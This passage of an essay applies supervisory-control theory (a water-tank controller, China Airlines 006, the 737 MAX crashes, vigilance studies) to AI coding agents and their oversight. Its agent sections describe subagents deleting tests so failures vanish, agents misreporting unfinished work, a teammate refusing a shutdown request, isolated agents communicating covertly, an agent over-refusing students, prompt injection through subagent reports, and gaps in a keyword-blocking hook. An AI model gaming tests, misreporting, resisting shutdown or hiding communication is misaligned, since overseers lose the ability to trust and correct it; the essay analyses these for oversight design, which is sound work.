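With *e* = 100 − *h*, combining these equations gives

10*e*″ + 2*e*′ + 0.1*e* = 0.04

For a tank that starts with no error, the solution is

*e* = 0.4 × [1 − (1 + *t*/10)*e*^(−*t*/10)]

where the *e* on the right is the base of natural logarithms. The error rises towards 0.4 centimetres and stops there. After 50 minutes the level is 99.6 centimetres, which on most displays is indistinguishable from normal. The valve opening, in percent, has meanwhile followed

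*v* = 50 + *t*(1 − *e*^(−*t*/10))

and has nearly reached 100. The leak is now as large as the building's consumption.

From this point the valve is saturated and the local loop can correct no further. After another *s* minutes the level has dropped by

0.04*s*²/(2 × 10) = 0.002*s*²

This is only 0.2 centimetres in the first 10 minutes but 1.8 in the first 30. An alarm set at 95 centimetres sounds 98 minutes after the leak begins. By then the leak is nearly 4 litres a minute, and the tank is losing 1.9 litres a minute with the valve fully open.

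### Alarms that sound earlier

The leak shows up in the TIS only as a signal to the valve that keeps rising, so an alarm on that signal, the valve effort, sounds earlier than an alarm on the level. Bainbridge similarly recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual movement of variables.

The limit is hard to choose. If the building's normal consumption varies between 1 and 3 litres a minute, the valve opening varies between 25 and 75 percent, so a limit below 75 percent would cause false alarms. With a limit of 80 percent, the alarm sounds 9 minutes after the leak begins if consumption is then 3 litres a minute, 31 minutes after if it is 2, and 55 minutes after if it is 1.

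A residual check avoids this dependence by comparing the measurement with what a model predicts. The difference is the residual. The estimator described earlier can serve as the model:

*g*′ = (*u* − *w*)/10 + 0.1(*h* − *g*)

Here *g* is the predicted level and *w* the metered consumption. Subtracting the equation for the true level leaves an equation for the gap *x* = *g* − *h*, in which *l* is the leak:

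*x*′ = *l*/10 − 0.1*x*

Neither the consumption nor the controller appears in it. For the growing leak, the gap is

*x* = 0.04(*t* − 10 + 10*e*^(−*t*/10))

It passes 0.2 centimetres after 12 minutes. At 50 minutes it is 1.6 centimetres, four times as much as the level itself has dropped.

| Alarm | Minutes after the leak begins | Size of the leak by then |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 0.2 centimetres below the prediction | 12 | 0.5 litres a minute |
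| Valve more than 80 percent open | 31 | 1.3 litres a minute |
| Valve fully open | 50 | 2 litres a minute |
| Level below 95 centimetres | 98 | 3.9 litres a minute |

The model does not have to be perfect. If the consumption meter reads 0.05 litres a minute too high or too low, the gap settles at 0.05 centimetres, well inside the limit. A more serious weakness is that different faults can produce the same gap. A leak, a partly blocked valve and a meter that reads far too low all leave the level lower than predicted.

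This check also misses some faults in the gauge. Because the estimator follows the reading, a constant bias disappears from the gap within an hour or so. If the gauge drifts upwards by 0.01 centimetres a minute, the gap stays at 0.1 centimetres and the alarm never sounds, while the TIS lets the true level fall by 14 centimetres a day. A second gauge would reveal the drift, but finding out which gauge is wrong requires a third gauge or a model that does not follow either of them.

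Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. She rejects graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually, as a goal for computers because it makes failures harder to monitor. But the TIS should not stop compensating as soon as it detects a leak in the tank, because the compensation that masks the leak also keeps the building supplied for almost an hour. The TIS can keep the level up and report how much it is compensating.

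### Flight 006

The autopilot of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, masked a failure in the same way in February 1985. The plane was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people aboard. According to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the outermost engine on the right did not respond when the automatic system commanded more thrust, and then it stopped producing power.

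With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, which moved panels on the wings, and it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees. As the aircraft slowed down, it needed more and more of this correction. The flight recorder shows what happened:

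| Time | Control wheel, degrees to the left | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7 | About 2 degrees left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20 | 3 degrees left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9 (the limit) | About 3 degrees left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9 | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22 | 23 degrees right |
| 10:14:50 | 20 | 64 degrees right |

For more than a minute the wheel turned steadily while the bank barely changed. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The captain was watching the falling airspeed, and his regular instrument scan did not include the position of the wheel. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, beginning the fall of about 30,000 feet mentioned earlier. Two people were seriously injured.

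The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Masking explains the first part of the accident better than the last. The crew knew that the engine had failed, but the autopilot concealed how much correction the failure required. Once the wheel reached its limit, the attitude indicators showed the bank growing for nearly a minute. The captain did not notice because his attention had narrowed to the airspeed indicator, right beside his attitude indicator. The first officer saw the bank and told the captain, but only around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot.

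An alarm on effort could have helped. If it had sounded when the autopilot turned the wheel past 15 degrees, the crew would have heard it by 10:13:10, 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain took over. The training manual already used the wheel as a measure of the imbalance. After an engine failure, pilots were supposed to trim the rudder until the wheel was approximately centred, then disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. The NTSB thought that a captain flying by hand would probably have been more alert to the growing force, because he would have had to make the corrections himself.

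### A false sensor on the 737 MAX

On Flight 006, the local loop had correct measurements but too little power to act on them. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a false measurement, and the loop that acted on it had plenty of power.

The loop was part of MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines had changed its handling at such angles. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

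On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots could stop each movement with switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS, which acted again after 5 seconds because the reading was still high. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

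MCAS responded as its designers intended to the angle it received, so nothing inside the loop looked like a failure. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault, and the design included an "AOA DISAGREE" message that was meant to appear when they differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. But because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which only about 20 percent of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not chosen it, so the message never appeared. Boeing had found the software error in 2017 and judged that it did not affect safety.

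The pilots had many symptoms of the fault, including a control column that shook to warn of a stall and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to KNKT, the instruments also contradicted the stall warning, because they showed a fairly level aircraft at a relatively high speed. Comparing the instruments with the warning amounts to a residual check done by eye. With the wings level and little vertical wind, the angle between wing and air is roughly the pitch of the nose minus the angle of climb. If the nose points 5 degrees up and the aircraft climbs at 2 degrees, the angle is about 3 degrees, but a sensor with this bias reads 24. A computer can do that subtraction many times a second, but the pilots were also holding the nose up, looking for a checklist and answering air traffic control.

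Boeing's safety assessment followed official guidance in assuming that a crew would respond within 3 seconds. The pilots did initially pull back on the column within about that time, but they were responding to the force on the column and had not identified its source. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and switch off the electric trim. Nobody had told either crew that MCAS existed. KNKT also found that Boeing had never simulated a false high reading when it assessed the hazard.

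The previous crew's success did not protect the next crew. The previous crew's captain reported the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column or the runaway stabiliser, and the engineer in Jakarta followed procedures that could not have found a biased angle sensor. KNKT concludes that the missing message contributed to the engineer's failure to find the fault, since the maintenance procedure for that message included a check of the sensor's values. The message might have made less difference to the pilots, because it came with no instructions on what to do.

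In March 2019 a false reading from the left sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. This crew had been told about MCAS after the first accident and did switch off the electric trim, but could not then move the stabiliser far enough by hand. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ too much. The computer still cannot determine which sensor is right, but it does not need to, because the aircraft can be flown safely without MCAS.

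### How well people monitor

Bainbridge doubts that people can watch for rare failures. She cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, which began with radar operators in the Second World War, for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the failures, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

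Her wording is stronger than Mackworth's data. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of these in the first half hour and about a quarter in the next. That decline would be serious for a reactor operator, but people still noticed most of the double steps. Real failures are far rarer than Mackworth's double steps, which probably makes them harder to catch.

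Bainbridge also objects that a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because designers automate decisions that a computer can make faster and more accurately than a person. The person can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, Bainbridge asks, how can it be good enough to decide which results to accept? She concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task". This is too pessimistic for a water tank, since anyone can see whether the level is right without repeating the controller's calculations. Her conclusion applies better to decisions whose results take a long time to appear or are hard to judge, such as the schedule for a complicated chemical batch.

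In 1979, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel tested whether people detect failures better when they control a system themselves. Participants either steered a cursor with a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen or watched an autopilot do it. From time to time the cursor's response to its controls changed abruptly, and participants had to report the change. They detected the changes faster when they were steering, with only slightly lower accuracy. In a later experiment, people who had practised steering were better at detecting failures as monitors than people who had practised only monitoring.

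One explanation is that a person who steers knows what they have just commanded and feels it in the hand, so they can compare the result with the command, as in the residual check described for the tank. A monitor sees only the result and so can't make this comparison. If so, showing the autopilot's commands on the display as well should give a monitor some of the same advantage.

Steering takes effort, which can cancel the advantage it gives in detecting failures. In 1977 Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry found that airline pilots in simulated instrument landings detected failures better when they monitored than when they flew by hand. Bainbridge writes that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control but may be just as poor as monitors at noticing changes in others. Being in the loop apparently helps a person detect failures in that loop, provided the work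 leaves them enough attention.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh examined how a system's past behaviour affects the person watching it. Twenty-four participants worked on a simplified flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When it missed one, the participants had to correct it themselves. For half of the participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the other half, it alternated between the two rates every 10 minutes.

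Participants whose automation varied in reliability detected about 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33 percent for those whose automation was constant. Since the automation caught about 72 percent of malfunctions on average in both halves of the experiment, roughly 5 percent went undetected by both person and machine when reliability varied and 19 percent when it was constant. A further group that only monitored the gauges detected malfunctions well with either kind of system. People therefore seem to withdraw attention from a consistent system mainly when they have other tasks. The captain of Flight 006 was in that position, dealing with an engine problem after the autopilot had worked for ten hours.

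Designers should not make automation less dependable to keep people alert. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a computer that has been deliberately made to fail more often. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how an operator may intervene too seldom because the system has always done well, or so often after a failure that the corrections disturb the process.

### The dispute over realistic control rooms

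In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study the effects of a higher degree of automation, in which the machine does more of the work of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people worse at handling failures and less aware of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The losses were most likely when automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action.

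Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory. They studied licensed nuclear operators using varying degrees of automation in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Many of the experiments that found the effect used students and simple tasks. Control-room operators have years of training, written procedures, alarms and colleagues, and the plant usually changes slowly enough for them to discuss what is happening.

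Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the degree of automation made no difference in that study, but denied that the study properly tested the lumberjack effect. Their objection has some merit. To test whether people who benefit from automation perform worse when it fails, an experiment needs automation that clearly helps them and then fails unexpectedly. Professional crews are also scarce, and an experimenter can easily miss a real effect with a small sample.

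The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to when we consider the control room as a whole. The laboratory experiments mostly measure one person with one screen and a competing task. A control room adds detectors, both human and automatic, so it may perform well even if each operator monitors as poorly as a student does. However, having more people does not guarantee that someone will intervene in time. Flight 006 had five trained flight crew, three of them on duty, and no one stopped the roll in time.

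### Should the human be the last detector?

Sheridan and Hennessy describe one of the main roles of people in these systems as backing up the automation when it fails or meets something unforeseen. A controller can mask its own difficulties, which seems a good reason to keep a person outside the loop as the final check, but that person can see only what the displays show. If the leak does not change the level, an operator watching the level is no more able to detect it than an alarm on the level and, unlike the alarm, gets tired.

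A simple calculation shows what a human check adds. Suppose an automatic check in the TIS misses 1 failure in 10, a check in the HIS also misses 1 in 10, and the supervisor misses half. If they miss failures independently, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 1 failure in 200. Now suppose that 5 percent of failures are faults in a sensor on which all three depend, and that none of them can detect these. The share that escapes is then

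0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.055

or about 1 in 18. Without the supervisor it would be 6 percent, so the supervisor hardly matters. A second sensor that exposes nine in ten of those shared faults cuts the total to about 1 percent. Where a person looks thus matters more than whether they come last.

Designers can instead assign each check to the level that first has the necessary information. The TIS can check that its actuators are within range and that two sensors agree. The HIS can compare readings with a model, compare one tank with its neighbours, and notice when messages stop. The supervisor can check what the computers cannot, mainly whether the goals still make sense. This division also suits the time available. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the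 consequences of failure are unacceptable.

It also spares the supervisor from checking everything twice. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made a system perform worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Designers cannot assign an alarm to a particular fault they have not imagined, but residual checks can catch some of these faults. The tank's alarm sounds whenever water goes missing, whether from a leak, theft or a pipe that nobody recorded. The supervisor must still find the cause, and the check cannot detect anything that its model includes as normal. More checks also mean more alarms, and at Three Mile Island the alarms themselves became part of the problem. If each of 20 tanks gives one false alarm a month and has one real leak a year, only about 1 alarm in 13 is real, and the supervisor may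 start to ignore them.

The supervisor then has less work, but it is harder because it consists of the cases that no program could settle. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing simulator practice if that is not feasible. Experiments by Kessel and Wickens support her suggestion, since skill gained in steering transferred to monitoring, although their participants practised on a much simpler system than a plant.

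Monthly tests can limit how long a tank's leak alarm stays broken unnoticed, without depending on the operator's vigilance. The operator opens a drain in the tank at a known rate and checks whether the alarm sounds. If the alarm fails on average once in ten years, and a failure goes unnoticed for half a month on average, it is out of order about 0.4 percent of the time. Without tests, it could be out of order for years before a real leak exposed the fault.

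## How far the architecture describes AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as editing a file or searching the web, and reading the results. The user sets the goal, watches the agent and sometimes steps in, much as a supervisor does with a remote arm. In some products, one model takes the user's instructions and passes parts of the work to other agents, an arrangement that resembles an HIS above several TIS.

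How closely an AI agent resembles this architecture depends on the answers to five questions. Which component closes a loop against the environment? Are the layers separate, or does one model fill both roles? Do commands pass only downwards? Who sets the subgoals? Do reports come from instruments or from text the subordinate writes?

### The parts of a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a convenient case because its documentation describes its parts in detail. The user types a request into the main conversation, where the language model Claude either does the work or delegates some of it to subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions. It works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns a summary.

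A model by itself can only produce text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term "agentic harness" for the surrounding software, which provides the tools and manages what the model reads. When the model outputs a request for a file edit or a test run, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context window.

| Supervisory control | Claude Code | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
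| Supervisor | The user | An automatic classifier may approve actions in the user's place |
| HIS | The main conversation | It can also edit files and run tests itself |
| TIS | A subagent with tools to change and run code | It uses the same model as the main conversation by default |
| Sensors | File searches, error messages and test results | The subagent chooses which of them to consult |
| Actuators | Edits and commands | They can also change the tests that serve as sensors |
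| Controlled process | The program under repair | It usually stays unchanged between edits |

Not every subagent is a TIS. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents can read code but not edit it, so they cannot correct anything. They gather information for the main conversation, which makes them part of the decision aid. The general-purpose subagent has all the tools a subagent can use and can close a loop.

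### One repair through the loops

Suppose an online shop's software has 200 automatic tests, small programs that check whether the main program behaves correctly. Three tests involving discounts fail. The user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests without changing the payment code, and Claude hands the job to a general-purpose subagent.

The subagent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again. Anthropic gives this sequence for such a request. One test still fails, and its error message points to a rounding problem. After a second edit, the next run shows no failures. The subagent has now gone around the local loop twice. The set point was zero failing tests, the test results were the measurement and the edits were the corrections.

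The subagent then writes a summary, and Claude passes the main points to the user. The user sees that the repaired code rounds discounts up, while the shop rounds them down, and asks for a change, which completes the supervisory loop.

The error in this local loop gives less guidance than the error in a water tank's level. If the water is 2 centimetres too low, that error indicates which way to move the valve and roughly how far. A failed test does not show which line to edit, so the model has to infer that from the error message and the code.

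Delay also matters less, because code stays as it is while the model works, just as rocks stayed in place for the Lunokhod drivers. The model usually runs in a data centre and the files are often on the user's computer, so each round of the local loop crosses the internet, but the subagent can wait for each result before making the next edit.

The lower layer is therefore needed mainly because of the volume of information. Anthropic recommends a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. If each of the three test runs prints 5,000 words and the summary has 100, the main conversation receives less than 1 percent of the text. A TIS at each water tank reduced the traffic on the shared line in the same way.

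### Whether there is a way back

The repair meets Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition of supervisory control because the second edit depended on the result of the first. The TIS is the model and the harness together, since closing this loop required both the model to work out a repair and the harness to run the test. If a subagent writes code and never runs it, the model and harness only translate a request into a program, which is supervisory control in the broad sense at most.

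In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to applying the language of loops to AI more generally. They redraw the 1978 diagram by Sheridan and his colleagues, in which information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the actuators. They accept this as a real loop with a person in it, but argue that decision-making systems have no equivalent. Such a system draws on many sources, and its decision does not normally feed back into them. For example, if a bank's program rejects a loan application, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so it cannot use the outcome to correct the decision.

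They also distinguish two meanings of being "in the loop": receiving information, as when colleagues keep someone in the loop, and changing what happens next, as a person in a control loop does. The phrase "human in the loop" blurs the two, so a company can use it to suggest that a system is safe without explaining what the person can do. They call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Working together hurt performance in decision tasks but improved it in tasks that involved creating something.

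A coding agent does have a return path, because it changes the program and then measures the effect. Wilson and colleagues themselves exempt robots and systems that learn from a person's feedback. Their objection therefore limits where the architecture applies without refuting it. The architecture can fit some of a single product's tasks and not others. An agent that repairs code and tests it closes a loop, but the same agent does not when asked which of two job applicants to interview. Their point about people applies even when the machine closes a loop, since a user who approves every action without reading it receives information but corrects nothing.

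### One model in two roles

Subagents run the same model as the main conversation unless the user or Claude chooses another. The layers differ mainly in what each can read and do. A subagent normally does not see the earlier conversation, and the user can restrict its tools, for instance by removing those for editing files. This separation is enough to meet the definition in Sheridan's glossary, which allows the human-interactive computer to be "part of a computer".

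Two programs on one processor share a power supply, and two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Suppose a subagent makes a certain kind of mistake in 20 percent of repairs, and a second subagent that checks the work overlooks 20 percent of these mistakes. If the oversights are independent, 4 percent of repairs leave with the mistake. If the two have the same blind spot for half of the mistakes, the figure is

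0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

or 12 percent. Running the checker on a different model might help, and so would a check that uses no model, such as a test.

The separation between the human-interactive and task-interactive computers disappears when Claude makes the repair in the main conversation, because the same model talks to the user and edits the files in one context window. When one industrial computer draws a screen and also controls a valve, an engineer can still find two programs and see which one sets the other's set point, but there is no such boundary to examine in Claude's main conversation.

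Claude Code can also have more than two layers. In 2026 Anthropic began allowing subagents to start their own subagents, up to five levels below the main conversation. For example, a reviewer can start a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. This is the recursion that Sheridan and Hennessy expected, but without the usual difference in speed between layers. Robots with a slow and a fast model use a smaller network for the fast layer, whereas a subagent on the fifth level may run the same model at the same speed as the top level.

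### More and deeper loops

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, regard AI systems as a continuation of automation and describe them as control architectures "with more and deeper nested loops". They use the same kind of loop for people and machines. In this loop, an input function forms a picture of the situation, a reference function contains goals and methods, and an output function acts to reduce the difference between the situation and the goals.

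Each function can contain further loops. In Schrills and Franke's example of a writing assistant, the input function may search the web repeatedly until it has enough information. The reference function may generate sample sentences so that the user can choose a tone, and the output function may check a doubtful word before continuing. Schrills and Franke argue that describing agents this way keeps the questions of automation research relevant, including what to automate and how people can stay aware of what the system is doing. They do not say when complicated self-control becomes agency.

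They then name three conditions for a good connection between person and machine. Input adequacy means the two together have enough correct information for the task. Reference consonance means their aims and methods do not contradict each other. Output operativity means each can act usefully. In the shop example, the tests and files gave enough information to make the tests pass, but input adequacy failed because the user's rule about rounding was missing. The wrong rounding rule that resulted was a failure of reference consonance.

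A critic can reply that the scheme excludes very little. If a thermostat, an author and a language model are all nested loops, describing an agent as nested loops does not by itself predict how it will behave. The nesting also differs from Sheridan's. His local loop runs through the equipment, while a loop inside an input function may only gather more text, so an agent can go around many such loops without checking the effect of an action. Describing the human and the agent in the same terms also does not establish which of them is in command.

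Schrills and Franke partly accept this, since they offer the model as a design heuristic and say that researchers must still test whether it predicts behaviour. The model is most useful for locating faults. A user who gets a bad repair can ask whether the agent lacked information, pursued a different aim or could not carry out the right action, and each problem needs a different remedy.

### Commands and messages

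With ordinary subagents, authority passes mostly one way. A subagent follows directions from the agent that launched it, but no message from another agent counts as the user's approval of an action. If a subagent needs permission, the harness passes the request to the user. According to Anthropic, a subagent's reports come back under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval in them carry no authority from the user.

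A tank's TIS needs no such header because a reading of 98 centimetres cannot be an instruction. A subagent's report, however, is text, as are Claude's instructions. If the subagent has read a web page containing the sentence "delete the backup files", that sentence can end up in the report, and the model above may act on it. Claude Code scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages and marks or slightly alters any it finds. Anthropic warns that the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious. Permission checks on every resulting action give firmer protection. The harness has to enforce the one-way rule, which in control hardware follows from the type of signal.

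People and models can influence each other without either giving orders. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, examined systems that recommend films or other items. The user's clicks change the recommendations, and the recommendations change what the user wants. They redrew Sheridan's diagram with the user as supervisor and again with the model as supervisor, and found that both versions fitted. So a diagram of influence is not enough to identify the supervisor without also knowing who can set goals, refuse and stop the process. In Claude Code the user has those powers, although Claude's reports and questions still influence how the user exercises them.

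Claude Code's experimental agent teams depart further from the hierarchy. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent and several teammates that can message one another directly and take the next free task from a shared list. The user can also message any teammate without going through the lead, much as an operator could enter NASREM at any level. A teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down if it explains why.

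The lead's authority is sometimes only formal. A teammate that has to plan before making changes sends its plan to the lead for approval, but the harness approves it on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. A record of approval therefore shows only that the request arrived. Permission checks still apply to edits and commands.

Messages between teammates are useful when, for example, five agents investigate rival explanations for a fault and try to disprove each other's. They also create dependencies. If a teammate finishes a task but fails to mark it as complete, tasks that depend on it cannot start. If two teammates edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's work, and the process then changes while each agent waits for its results.

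Agents may also communicate through channels their designers don't know about. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an investigation in which agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. The architecture assumes that subordinates influence each other only through the level above or through the process they control. When that assumption fails, a supervisor cannot treat several agreeing reports as independent evidence. Stopping one agent also may not stop what it started, because others may already have its information.

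### Who sets the subgoals

In the nut-removal program, a person wrote the order of the steps, the force limit and what the program should do after each result. A user who types "fix the failing tests" supplies almost none of this. Claude writes the subagent's task, even when the user picks which subagent to use, and the subagent chooses its own steps. The model also decides when to stop. In the simplest kind of loop, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

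Claude's delegation to subagents fits Sheridan's scheme, in which the human-interactive computer turns requests into subgoals. A conventional human-interactive computer uses rules that somebody wrote and tested beforehand, whereas Claude writes a new instruction each time. If Claude leaves out a restriction set by the user, such as a ban on touching the payment code, the subagent may never receive it. Users can put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which most subagents load, though the Explore and Plan subagents skip it. By approving the general task, the user thus authorizes all the subgoals as well as the individual actions.

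*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on Sheridan to describe how a person can keep control of an AI agent. It starts from the dilemma that people lose the benefit of an agent that works by itself if they review every action, but may find harm too late if they review only the overall pattern.

Baum and colleagues resolve this by shifting the supervisor's effort away from monitoring, which people do poorly and which an agent's many small actions make harder. The supervisor instead puts more effort into planning and teaching before the agent starts, and into learning after it finishes. Beforehand, the supervisor writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should consider, and the conditions under which it must hand a case back. Afterwards, the supervisor inspects what happened and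 revises the agenda.

One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away students far more often than other people, which conflicts with the leader's duty to supervise them. The agenda should therefore state that duty in advance and include a trigger for this kind of drift.

A count of refusals could serve as that trigger. Suppose a quarter of all requests come from students and the agent refuses 20 requests in a week. If it refused everyone at the same rate, about 5 of those refusals would go to students, and 12 or more would go to them only about once in a thousand weeks. A program could therefore alert the research leader when refusals to students reach 12 in a week. There may be an innocent reason, such as students asking at shorter notice, but the leader can then decide whether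 it is good enough.

One objection to this account is that an agenda has no effect unless the agent follows it. Baum and colleagues agree, and they ask for technical limits on the agent as well as training that makes it responsive to the agenda. Another objection is that people cannot foresee every case. Baum and colleagues propose revising the agenda repeatedly, which works well for declined meetings, because the leader can apologise and reschedule, but badly when the first failure is irreversible. For example, Claude Code can restore files it has edited but not a remote database it has changed. The person still needs a chance to refuse such actions beforehand.

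The inspection stage also depends on the records. Baum and colleagues want the person to review logs and the system's justifications for its choices. If the agent wrote those justifications, they may describe its conduct inaccurately, and the person will then use the next agenda to correct the wrong problem.

### Reports in the subordinate's own words

A subagent writes its own account of its work, whereas a gauge shows the water level whether or not that level is right. The subagent may write "all tests now pass" because it ran the tests and they passed, because it misread the results, or without having run them. Its account is therefore another kind of report, in addition to the command sent, the measured state and the computer's estimate.

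Two past bugs in Claude Code show what can go wrong when an agent supervises subagents. In versions before 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished. In versions before 2.1.199, when a server error ended a subagent's run, Claude could receive the error text as if it were the subagent's findings. Anthropic fixed both bugs by changing how the program handles the end of a run. The harness now notifies Claude when a background subagent finishes, and Claude waits for that notification before reporting results.

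The value of a report depends on how often it would look the same if the work were wrong. Suppose 20 percent of repairs are wrong, and the subagent reports success for every good repair and for half of the wrong ones. After a report of success, the chance that the repair is wrong is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11

Now suppose the harness itself runs a set of tests that every good repair passes and only 1 wrong repair in 10 passes. After a pass, the chance is

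0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

or about 2 percent.

Claude Code lets users add such checks with hooks, small programs that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before a command or after an edit. One hook in Anthropic's documentation is meant to let a subagent read a database but not change it. It blocks any command that contains a word such as INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE, regardless of how the model describes the command.

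However, the hook is reliable only within narrow limits. It would block a harmless search for records that contain the word "update", and it would let through a command that runs a stored file of database changes, because the forbidden words are in the file rather than the command. On macOS and Linux, the hook blocks nothing if the user forgets to make its script executable. Anthropic therefore suggests testing the hook by asking the subagent to attempt an UPDATE, much as one might open a drain to test a leak alarm.

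A subagent that can edit the tests can also interfere with the measurement. If it deletes the check for a correct discount, the failure count falls to zero even though the shop still charges the wrong price. This is worse than ordinary masking because nobody has compensated for the fault. Blocking edits to the test files would keep the measurement independent of the subagent, but the user would then have to update the tests whenever the program's intended behaviour changes.

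### How often people still step in

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live (2026), a technology news site, reports from OpenAI's post that people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

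A rough calculation shows what this means for the supervisor. If interventions occur at random and average *m* per task, the share of tasks without any is

*e*^(−*m*)

For this share to be below one half, *m* must exceed 0.69. With six-hour tasks, that is at least one intervention for every 8.7 hours of an agent's work. A researcher who runs four agents at once would have to step in at least every 2.2 hours on average. The true rate may be much higher, because the figure counts a task with ten interventions the same as a task with one. It also excludes failed tasks.

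According to Gear Live, a growing share of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once, and agents logged about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a person worked. Four agents are few compared with 20 water tanks, but a research task needs far more attention than a steady water level. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the workday figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI cautions that such data are easy to measure but can be hard to interpret.

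People currently choose the research tasks, so the supervisor still sets the goals. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it would work under human supervision. According to Fortune (2026), the planned system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It would take over part of the planning, the first of the supervisor's five tasks, and people would have to supervise its choice of goals as well as its work.

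The intervention rate can fall because agents make fewer mistakes, but also because researchers trust them too much or have too many to watch, so a falling rate would not by itself show that agents had become ready for this. A high rate is also ambiguous, because some interventions keep a task from failing while others only express a preference or answer a question. OpenAI could separate these cases by withholding help from a random sample of low-risk tasks and measuring how much more often they failed than similar tasks that received help.
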